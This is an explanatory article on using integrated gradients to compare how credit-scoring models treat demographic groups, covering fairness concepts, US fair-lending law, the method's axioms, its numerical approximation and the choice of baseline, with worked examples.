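# Integrated gradients for comparing how a model treats demographic groups: method, assumptions and failure modes

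## What integrated gradients is and why it is used to compare groups

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. For example, a loan score of 1.0 might break down into 0.7 for the applicant's credit record and 0.3 for income. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG as a way to understand and debug neural networks. Fairness researchers have since used it to compare these breakdowns across demographic groups, to find out whether a model relies on the same information for everyone.

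*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) describes two loan applicants from different groups whose finances are nearly identical. The model approves both, but credit score and income drive one approval, while employment history and collateral drive the other. A regulator who looked only at the decisions would see nothing wrong, because the decisions don't show whether the model approved both applicants for the same reasons.

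### The basic terms

A model here is a mathematical function that turns facts about an applicant, called features, into a score. Features might include income, credit score and years in the current job. The raw score, called the logit, can be any positive or negative number. A fixed formula converts it into a probability, and the lender approves everyone above some cut-off. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of 1 gives about 73%. At high logits the probability hardly changes (going from a logit of 4 to 5 raises it from 98.2% to 99.3%), so *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) explains the logit rather than the probability.

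The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the logit changes when that feature changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If one more year in the job adds 0.2 to the logit, the gradient is 0.2 per year. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's weight, so it is the same for every applicant. In a neural network, it varies from one applicant to the next. It can even be zero for an applicant whose logit has levelled off, although the feature did a lot to raise the logit to that level.

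IG avoids this problem by averaging each feature's gradient along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the real applicant. It then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline to the applicant. The result, called the feature's attribution, is how much the feature contributed to this applicant's output relative to the baseline. The attributions add up to the applicant's logit minus the baseline's logit, a property called completeness.

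Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they use a black image to represent absence. Loan applicants have no obvious equivalent, because lenders see a person with no income and no credit history as far from neutral.

An example shows what attributions can reveal and how they can mislead. Suppose a model uses only credit score and years in the current job, and the baseline is an applicant with a score of 650, five years in the job and a logit of 0. One lender uses the same formula for everyone, which adds 0.01 to the logit for each point of credit score above 650 and 0.2 for each year in the job above five. Another lender uses a separate formula for each group. For A's group, it adds 0.02 per point of credit score above 650 and ignores years in the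 job. For B's group, it adds 0.4 per year in the job above five and ignores credit score.

| Lender | Applicant | Credit score | Years in job | Attribution to credit score | Attribution to job | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One formula | A | 750 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One formula | B | 650 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two formulas | A | 700 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Two formulas | B | 700 | 7.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

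All four applicants have a 73% probability, and both lenders produce the same attributions. But only the lender with two formulas applied a double standard, since its two applicants were identical. The other lender applied one formula to two people who differed. So an attribution gap, meaning any measured difference between groups in their attributions, does not establish a double standard. To tell these lenders apart, an auditor has to compare matched pairs, which are people from different groups who are similar on the features that ought to count.

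### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Most measures of fairness in machine learning concern outcomes, that is, equality between groups in decisions or error rates. Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds looks at error rates instead. It requires the model to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay (the true positive rate), and also the same share of each group among people who would default (the false positive rate). In symbols, with Ŷ for the decision, Y for the true outcome and A for the group,

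P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = g′)

for y = 0 and y = 1 and for every pair of groups g and g′.

A model can satisfy one of these measures and fail another. Suppose one group contains 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default, while another contains 150 and 50. A model that approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in both groups satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 50% of the first group and 65% of the second, so it fails demographic parity.

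Equal error rates don't show whether the model applied the same criteria to both groups, because both measures are ratios of counts and don't include the features. For example, the 80% of repayers approved in one group could all have been approved for meeting a credit score threshold, and the 80% approved in the other for meeting a threshold on years in the job, and the difference in error rates would still be zero.

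Procedural fairness means using the same decision criteria, weighted the same way, for every group. The idea comes more from social psychology and philosophy than from computer science. Popoola and Sheppard trace it to John Rawls and to the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 named consistency as a core part of a just procedure, meaning that the same rules apply to all persons at all times. Popoola and Sheppard sort cases by whether a person and a counterpart from the opposite group get the same decision, and by whether they get similar attributions. They are most concerned with what they call "Regime B", in which the two get the same decision but dissimilar attributions, because measures of outcome fairness cannot detect it.

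A uniform procedure can also produce unequal outcomes. A lender that applies one formula to everyone will approve fewer people from a group whose credit scores are lower on average. Attribution methods cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because it is a moral and legal question.

### Disparate treatment in US lending law

Disparate treatment, a concept in US law close to procedural unfairness, means treating an applicant differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids it in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.4 General rules*, the ban covers the criteria for judging creditworthiness and applies with or without a conscious intent to discriminate.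 One example given there is a creditor who relaxes credit standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly situated minority applicant.

Disparate impact is a different theory, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because it falls harder on one group without a good business reason. Regulation B recognised it for decades as the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in effect since 21 July 2026, removed it. Neutral criteria now fall under the ban only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. The change may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, reported the suit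 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Popoola and Sheppard write that different reasoning behind the same approval constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA. That is plausible for a lender who runs one formula for men and another for women, but it seems hasty for a model that applies one formula to everyone and takes no protected attribute as input. Attributions from such a model may differ only because the applicants do. The official commentary in the CFPB rule tends to support this view. It bars credit-scoring systems from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable, and says that such systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. An attribution gap gives a lender's lawyers little more than a reason to look further.

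### Three questions behind a group comparison

People who compare attributions by group may have different questions in mind, and evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

Auditors can use IG to investigate whether a model uses a protected attribute directly or relies on a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about the attribute, such as postcode in a city with segregated housing. When a model's output does not depend on a feature, the attribution to that feature is always zero, so a nonzero attribution to sex shows that the model uses sex. An attribution of zero is much weaker evidence that the model ignores sex. IG multiplies by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's value, so if the baseline is a woman, every woman gets an attribution of zero for sex, however heavily the model relies on it. Proxies are harder to test. A large attribution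 to postcode shows that the score depends on postcode, but to learn whether postcode is standing in for race, an auditor needs data on the racial makeup of each postcode, which the model does not contain.

*Does the model weight legitimate features differently by group?* This is the question about the two approved applicants, and it is the closest to procedural fairness. Someone must first decide which features are legitimate. Popoola and Sheppard count a feature as legitimate if it reflects the ability to repay, fair-lending rules permit it, and it is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio meet these criteria, but residential zip code does not, because historical redlining tied it to race. These are judgements about lending, and two competent auditors could classify features differently and get different answers from the same model.

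*Are the explanations equally accurate for each group?* Popoola and Sheppard review earlier work that includes a 2022 study by Dai and colleagues, who found that explanations may be less informative for minority groups. This matters even to an auditor who cares only about how the model treats people. If a model applies one standard to everyone, but the attributions describe its behaviour accurately for a large group and poorly for a small one, the comparison will show a gap, and the auditor may mistake a measurement error for a difference in treatment. Inaccurate explanations can also hide a real difference, sometimes deliberately. The same review cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that explanations can be manipulated to hide bias.

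### What an attribution is not

An IG attribution describes how a model's output depends on its inputs, relative to a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues deliberately required the method to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every possible input must receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside. IG therefore cannot show which internal steps a network took to reach its output, and much of the writing on this subject overstates what IG shows when it refers to a model's "reasoning".

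An attribution also does not show cause and effect in the world. A high attribution to years in the job does not mean that staying in a job makes people repay their loans. It does not even mean that this applicant would have scored higher by staying longer, since income and savings would probably have changed too.

An attribution depends on the baseline as much as on the applicant. In the example of the lender with one formula, keeping the model and the applicants the same but changing the baseline from five years in the job to ten lowers both applicants' attributions to time in the job. Applicant B's drops from 1.0 to zero, and applicant A's drops from zero to −1.0.

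### Where the method came from

Integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that goes back to work by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1974. Suppose two towns share a water plant whose cost is the square of the total amount they draw. One town draws 1 unit and the other draws 3, so the bill is 16. An extra unit would then cost about 8, but charging both towns 8 per unit would collect 32, twice what the plant costs. The Aumann–Shapley rule instead charges the average cost of an extra unit as both demands scale up together from zero. That cost rises steadily from 0 to 8, so the average is 4, and the towns pay 4 and 12, which covers the bill.

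IG applies the same method to a model, with the model's output in place of the cost, features in place of the towns' demands, and a baseline in place of zero demand. Sundararajan and colleagues tried it on image, text and chemistry models. They justified it with axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the data. The same problem arises when comparing groups.

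Completeness is probably the method's main attraction for comparing groups. If two applicants share a baseline, the differences between their attributions add up to the difference between their logits, so an auditor can divide a gap in scores among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues make a related point about models whose numerical score matters in itself, such as one that sets insurance premiums from people's credit features. The method needs a model with usable gradients, so it works for neural networks and logistic regression but not for decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

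## Computing the attributions for one person

### The formula

To compute integrated gradients for one applicant, an auditor needs the model F, the applicant's features x and the baseline's features x′. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α is a position on the path, which runs from the baseline at α = 0 to the applicant at α = 1. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) describes an imaginary applicant at that position. If the baseline has five years in the job and the real applicant has ten, the imaginary applicant at α = 0.4 has seven. Every other feature has also moved 40% of the way, because the path is a straight line. The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point, and the integral averages it over the path. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the feature's total change from baseline to applicant.

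Multiplying the average gradient for years in the job, in logits per year, by the change in years gives an attribution in logits. Attributions for income and years in the job are therefore on the same scale, whether the lender records income in dollars or thousands of dollars. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, an implementation for PyTorch models, has a setting that leaves out the multiplication and returns only the average gradient. Those averages depend on the units and don't add up to the change in the logit.

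### Why the applicant's own gradient is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a function of one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is 0, so multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 0, although x is the only feature and the output rose by 1. Using the gradient at the baseline instead gives 1 × 2 = 2, twice the actual rise. IG averages the gradient along the path, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, equal to the rise in output.

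A credit model could behave like this if its score rose with savings only up to a cap. Plain gradients would then assign savings zero attribution for anyone above the cap. If most of one group had savings above the cap and most of another had savings below it, an auditor using plain gradients would find an attribution gap between the groups, even though the lender applied the same formula to everyone.

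### Completeness and the other axioms

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output at position α on the path. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating a rate of change from 0 to 1 gives the total change, g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side one feature at a time gives the sum of the attributions. So

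Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The derivation needs a gradient at almost every point on the path. Networks built from ReLUs have kinks where the gradient jumps, but these cause no problem if the path only crosses them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example where the path runs along a kink. IG is undefined for F = max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The same problem could arise for a lender whose model uses the higher of two co-borrowers' incomes, when both earn the same. Software would still return numbers, because it picks some gradient at a kink by convention.

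Sundararajan and colleagues also require sensitivity, which means that if an applicant differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test in the example above, while IG passes because completeness assigns the whole difference in output to that feature. IG satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradients of F, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Linearity means that if a lender's score is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.

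The claim that only IG satisfies these axioms is common, but the original argument for it had gaps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn review the counterexamples published since then, including some from their own earlier work, and prove four replacement results, each using a different set of axioms. The uniqueness claim is sound if it is stated with one of those sets, but not if it leaves the axioms unspecified.

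### Approximating the average

Nobody can integrate the gradient of a typical neural network by hand, so software averages it over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each one, which is called a right-hand sum:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

A small model shows how far off this can be. Let F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an applicant at (2, 1), so that the output rises from 0 to 5. The gradient for x₁ is 1 + x₂, which equals 1 + α on the path. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 1 + x₁, or 1 + 2α on the path. Its average is 2, and the change is 1, so the attribution is 2. (The terms x₁ and x₂ account for 2 and 1 of these, and IG splits the 2 from the product term equally.)

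| Method | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Total | Error in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 2 | 5 | none |
| Right-hand sum, 1 step | 4 | 3 | 7 | 40% |
| Right-hand sum, 4 steps | 3.25 | 2.25 | 5.5 | 10% |
| Right-hand sum, 20 steps | 3.05 | 2.05 | 5.1 | 2% |
| Midpoint rule, any number of steps | 3 | 2 | 5 | none |

The right-hand sum is too high because both gradients grow along the path, and it uses the gradient at the end of each step, where it is highest. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound for the left-hand sum, which uses the gradient at the start of each step instead. Each step contributes an error of at most half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves the total error, and applicants whose gradients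 change quickly along the path have larger errors than those whose gradients barely change.

The midpoint rule takes the gradient in the middle of each step. It is exact here because the gradients change at a steady rate, so those below the midpoint value in one half of each step balance those above it in the other half. Gauss–Legendre quadrature improves on this by choosing both the points and their weights. With m points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this property in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They build a network entirely out of polynomials, so eight points are enough to make its attributions exact up to rounding error.

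This guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary networks. For example, if the input to the savings-cap function above is 3 rather than 2, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 a third of the way along the path. An approximation with four midpoints then gives an attribution of 0.75, but the correct value is 1.

### How the approximation can create a gap

In the earlier model F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the applicant at (2, 1) and another at (3, 0) both have an attribution to x₁ of exactly 3. A right-hand sum with four steps gives 3.25 for the first applicant. It gives 3 for the second, because that applicant's x₂ stays at 0 and the gradient for x₁ is therefore 1 all along the path. If the first applicant were typical of one group and the second of another, the auditor would report a gap of 0.25 that came entirely from approximating the integral.

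Too few steps can also hide a difference. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) measures how much the similarity of a language model's attributions differs between conditions, using one to seven steps. The difference was 0.06 with one step, and its 95% interval included zero. It was 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with seven.

### How many steps to use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. They advised developers to check that the attributions roughly add up to the change in output, and to add steps if they don't.

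The usual choice in software is 50 steps. Captum uses 50 by default, as does Seldon's usage example for its Alibi library, and both libraries use Gauss–Legendre quadrature. TensorFlow's tutorial also defaults to 50 steps, but it averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Its main example uses 240 steps, and it warns that an accurate answer can take thousands.

Recent papers suggest that no single number of steps suits every model. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) recommends 8 steps for explaining a graph-based model of the Earth system on a local machine with a graphics processor. For an image model, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports errors below 1% of the change in output at the smallest number of steps tried, and negligible errors at 64. Language models seem to need far more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful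 Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for a Qwen model, which converged more slowly. The number can vary even within one calculation. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

Popoola and Sheppard compute attributions during training to penalise differences between groups, and typically use a right-hand sum with only 8 or 16 steps. Using so few is understandable when every training update repeats the calculation. An audit of a finished credit model has much less reason to limit the number of steps. Each step requires one gradient per applicant, so 300 steps for 10,000 applicants means 3 million gradients, which is little computation for a network with a few dozen inputs. A sensible procedure is to start at 50 steps and keep doubling the number, for every applicant in both groups,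 until the attributions stop changing.

### Reporting the error by group

The completeness error is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the true change in output. Captum can return this error for each person as the convergence delta, but the option is off by default.

A 5% tolerance may be fine for explaining one decision but can be too loose for comparing groups. If applicants typically score 4 logits above the baseline, 5% is 0.2 logits, so an attribution gap of 0.1 could be entirely approximation error. The error has to be small compared with the gap the auditor wants to report.

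Auditors should also report the approximation error separately for each group, because it may well differ between them and an average over everyone would mostly reflect the larger group. If the baseline resembles a typical member of the majority, minority applicants will tend to be further from it, and the gradient can change more along a longer path. Auditors should use absolute errors, since positive and negative errors cancel in a plain average, and should include the worst cases.

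Percentage errors can mislead for applicants whose logit is close to the baseline's. An error of 0.02 on a difference of 0.01 is 200%, though an error that small hardly matters. Reporting the error in logits avoids this problem, as does dividing a group's total absolute error by its total absolute change in output.

### What completeness cannot check

Completeness checks only the sum of the attributions, so errors in different features can cancel. Take F = x₁² − x₂², where x₁ might be savings and x₂ debt, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an applicant at (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. A right-hand Riemann sum with four steps gives 1.25 and −1.25. Both are 25% too large in magnitude, but the completeness error is zero because they add up to zero, the true change in output.

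Doubling the number of steps reveals the problem, because eight steps give 1.125 and −1.125. *GNN-VIEW* uses a similar check, correlating the attributions from m steps with those from 2m. But correlation ignores overall scale, so in this example it would be perfect even though the attributions changed. For comparing groups, the largest change in any attribution, in logits, is a better measure.

Some methods pass the completeness check automatically. *IG-Lens* (2026), which traces a language model's output through its layers, credits each step with the observed change in output instead of the gradient, so its totals match for any number of steps. An auditor using such a method can't tell from a completeness error of zero whether the steps were fine enough.

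An exact calculation does not show that the comparison was sensible. Sarpong and Commey use the model F = x₁x₂ with an input of (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each feature 0.5. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both results satisfy completeness, so completeness cannot help to choose between the baselines. It cannot help to choose a path either, because any smooth path with the same endpoints gives the same total. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Causal Integrated Gradients* before choosing a path of their own.

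Large attributions can also come from a part of the path where the output hardly moves. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examined this in three image classifiers, using 2,500 images. In one, Inception-v3, the logit completed 90% of its rise after an average of 28% of the path. Attributions from the rest of the path were about 2.5 times as large in total magnitude as those from the first part, but they summed to only 10% of the total because large positive and negative values nearly cancelled. Leaving out that part of the path gave attributions that better predicted which pixels mattered when removed.

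An image has many thousands of pixels whose attributions can cancel in this way, so the effect is probably weaker in a credit model with twenty features. Checking for it still takes little work. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path, and an auditor could do this for a sample of people from each group.

### Logit or probability

F can be any output that changes smoothly with the features. This rules out the approve-or-decline decision, because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where the decision jumps. In practice F is either the logit or the probability, and the choice between them can create or remove an attribution gap.

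For a logit z, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its gradient for any feature is the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). That multiplier is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.018 at a logit of 4. Since p depends on all of a person's features, income's attribution for the probability also depends on the applicant's other features, even when the logit is a weighted sum of the features.

Suppose a model of that simple kind gives the baseline a logit of 0, or a probability of 0.5, and an applicant's income adds 1 to the logit. If nothing else differs from the baseline, the probability rises to 0.731 and income's attribution is the whole increase, 0.231. For another applicant with the same income, other features add 3 more, so the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.982, an increase of 0.482. Income accounts for a quarter of the rise in the logit at every point on the path, so its attribution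 is a quarter of the increase, or about 0.120. If we attribute the logit instead of the probability, income's attribution is 1 for both applicants.

If the first applicant is typical of one group and the second of another, probability attributions will make income look almost twice as important for the first group, even though the model treats income the same way for everyone. Matching people on income alone would not remove this gap, because their other features cause it.

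The probability attributions are correct. Income raises the second applicant's probability by less, and a lender that sets interest rates by the probability of default may want to know that. But the logit is better for checking whether a model weights the same criteria in the same way for every group. Popoola and Sheppard note that the logit also gives more stable attributions during training.

Converting each person's attributions to shares of the total makes the two scales agree in the example, where income's share is a quarter on both, but not in general. In a neural network, the features' gradients can change along the path, and the factor p(1 − p) gives less weight to stretches where the probability is close to 0 or 1, so the shares can also differ between scales.

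Published work on attribution methods is often vague about which output it explains, as *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) points out. An auditor can easily attribute the probability by accident. Code adapted from TensorFlow's tutorial does this unless the auditor changes that step, and Captum attributes whatever the supplied function returns.

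If a network has two outputs, one logit for approval and one for refusal, the auditor should explain the difference between them, because the probability depends only on that difference. A feature that adds 1 to both logits has no effect on the decision, yet it gets an attribution of 1 if the auditor explains the approval logit alone. By linearity, subtracting the refusal logit's attributions from the approval logit's gives the attributions for the difference. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same property to explain why a language model favours one output over another.

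## Choosing a baseline

### What counts as absence

IG attributions can be interpreted only relative to a baseline. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of attribution in geoscience, points out that this holds even for very simple models. Suppose a score rises by 0.02 for each thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $60,000. Income contributes 1.2 relative to a baseline of $0, 0.2 relative to $50,000 and −0.4 relative to $80,000, and all three values are correct.

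The baseline represents the absence of the features. Absence was easy to define in the cost-sharing problems that IG comes from, since a town that draws no water from a shared plant is not using it. But a credit model usually needs a number in every field, and zero can be a bad choice. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) imagine a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with an all-zeros baseline, a patient at that level gets an attribution of exactly 0 for blood sugar because the patient's value matches the baseline's.

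The other patients' attributions are just as odd, as a made-up example shows. Suppose blood sugar, x, is the only feature, its healthy level is 5, and the logit for risk of death is (x − 5)²/4.

| Blood sugar | Risk logit | Attribution, baseline of 0 | Attribution, baseline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1 | −5.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | −6.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | −5.25 | 1 |

With the zero baseline, blood sugar appears to lower the risk for every patient except the one who is dying from their blood sugar level. The arithmetic is right, since the others are much safer than someone with no blood sugar, but no doctor would ask for that comparison. With a healthy blood sugar level as the baseline, the attributions show how much each patient's blood sugar adds to the risk.

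### Common baselines and what they miss

Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations use a zero baseline by default. For images, this baseline is a black picture, so IG gives no credit to black pixels, even when they make up most of the object, as with a killer whale. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black baseline by arguing that people describe an image relative to black, just as they describe a car's speed relative to the ground. But they report that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a completely black image, so black is not an empty input to the model. Their argument also doesn't apply to loan applications, where zero is far from neutral.

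In tabular data, a zero baseline can mean a raw value of zero or the feature's mean. Developers often standardise features before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, after which zero stands for the mean (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*). If two auditors both report a zero baseline, one may have compared applicants with an impossible person, whose raw features are all zero, and the other with an average one.

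A mean baseline uses each feature's average value to represent its absence, so a feature on which the applicant is average gets no attribution. The mean may also match no actual applicant. If half of a lender's applicants have just started their jobs and half have held theirs for 20 years, the mean job tenure is 10 years. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains cancer diagnoses from tissue slides, warns that the mean of a dataset often favours the dominant class. Most borrowers repay, so a lender's mean baseline would probably resemble a good borrower.

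A blurred image used as a baseline represents missing information as lost detail. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this gives more attribution to fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. Loan features have no natural neighbours, since column order in a table is arbitrary. When Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) applied blurring to tables in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, they had to average the result over 1,000 random column orderings. It is hard to say what we would learn about a loan by comparing it with such a baseline.

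Random-noise baselines are commonly uniform or Gaussian. Uniform noise draws each feature independently from its full range, which assumes that all values are equally plausible and that features are unrelated, so it can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years in the job. A single draw can also land close to the applicant's real income, in which case income gets almost no attribution. Gaussian noise is usually centred on the applicant's own values, so it represents the absence of a feature as a small change from the applicant's value. In a linear model, these random changes average out to zero over many draws, so every feature's average attribution approaches zero, however large its weight.

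Sturmfels and colleagues also consider a maximum-distance baseline, which sets each feature to whichever end of its range is further from the actual value. This can give similar people very different attributions. If incomes range from $0 to $200,000 and the score rises by 0.01 per thousand dollars, an applicant earning $99,000 gets a baseline of $200,000 and an attribution of −1.01, while one earning $101,000 gets a baseline of $0 and an attribution of +1.01.

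A person drawn from the training data is a realistic baseline, but the choice of person is arbitrary, and IG assigns zero attribution to any feature on which the applicant and that person match. The usual remedy is to average the attributions over many such people.

### Expected gradients

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced this averaging under the name expected gradients. Let D be a distribution of baselines, such as the training data. The attribution to feature i is

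EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, software draws k pairs of a baseline and a position, computes the term in brackets for each pair, and averages the results. Completeness still holds in a modified form, with the attributions adding up to the applicant's output minus the average output over all the baselines.

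Expected gradients give the same answer as a mean baseline in a linear model, but the two can differ in other models. Suppose half of the patients in the blood sugar example are at 3 and half are at 7. Their mean is 5, so a mean baseline gives a patient at 5 an attribution of 0. Expected gradients give that patient 0 − 1 = −1, because the patient's risk logit is 0 and the average among real patients is 1. The second answer seems more useful, since a healthy level lowers the patient's risk compared with the other patients.

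Expected gradients converge more slowly than IG because the estimate averages over people as well as positions along the path. Sturmfels and colleagues found that they came less close to completeness than IG with the same number of samples. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. If incomes in the reference data have a standard deviation of $30,000 and the score rises by 0.02 per thousand dollars, the typical error in income's attribution is 0.06 after 100 draws and 0.03 after 400.

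An auditor who uses randomly sampled baselines should use the same sample for every applicant. In a linear model, the sampling error is then identical for everyone and cancels when the auditor compares groups. If each applicant gets a new sample, the error doesn't cancel, and in a small group it could look like a difference in attributions between groups.

Computing time matters more in training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) timed the training of an image network with expected gradients, using 32 reference samples. Each iteration took 1.12 seconds, compared with 0.0086 seconds for the paper's own method, which is about 130 times faster. An audit of a small credit model happens once, so computing time is a weak reason to avoid expected gradients there.

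Averaging over baselines still requires someone to choose the distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several attempts to make the choice less arbitrary, including sets of baselines picked by proportional sampling and schemes that weight candidates by their suitability. In one particle physics application, researchers averaged over background events and got more meaningful attributions than with a zero baseline. That choice suits physicists who want to know what distinguishes a signal from background. A lender could average over all applicants, approved applicants or borrowers who repaid, and these choices would give different attributions.

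Averaging attributions over several baselines can also hide disagreement between them. If half of the reference applicants earn $40,000 and half earn $80,000, the income of someone earning $60,000 gets an attribution of +0.4 against the first half and −0.4 against the second, which averages to zero. Reporting the spread alongside the average would reveal this.

### The coding of a protected attribute

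The baseline most clearly affects the attribution to the protected attribute itself. Suppose a lender's model includes sex, coded 0 for women and 1 for men, with a weight of +1. The model gives every man a score one logit higher than a woman with an otherwise identical application.

| Baseline value for sex | Attribution to sex, women | Attribution to sex, men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
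| 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 |

The model is the same in every row. With a baseline of 0, the model appears to give men a bonus and to ignore sex when scoring women. With a baseline of 1, it appears to penalise women and to ignore sex when scoring men. If 70% of the people in the training data are men, the mean baseline is 0.7, which gives everyone a nonzero attribution. Expected gradients over the same data would give the same attributions. If half of the lender's applicants were later women, the mean would fall to 0.5 and the attributions would change to −0.5 for women and +0.5 for men, even though the model had not changed.

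The attribution to sex differs by 1 between men and women in every row, and this difference is the quantity an auditor needs. It is constant because the model adds the effect of sex to the score and both groups share a baseline. If an auditor ignores the sign of the attributions and compares only their size, sex will misleadingly seem to matter only for men, only for women, or more than twice as much for women as for men, depending on the baseline.

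A zero baseline is also a problem for attributes with more than two categories. Haug and colleagues point out that if a feature's categories are labelled 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 0 is one of the categories and does not mean that the information is missing. Developers often give each category its own column instead, with a 1 in the column for the person's category and 0 in the rest. But a zero baseline then describes a person who belongs to no category, and the model's output for that person can be arbitrary.

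For example, one version of a model adds 0 for group A and −0.5 for group B. Another version adds 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, but starts everyone's score 1 lower. Both versions give every real applicant the same score. With a zero baseline, the attributions to group membership are 0 and −0.5 in the first version, which looks like a penalty for group B, and 1 and 0.5 in the second, which looks like a bonus for everyone. Using the mean of each group column as the baseline and summing the attributions across those columns gives the same result for both versions.

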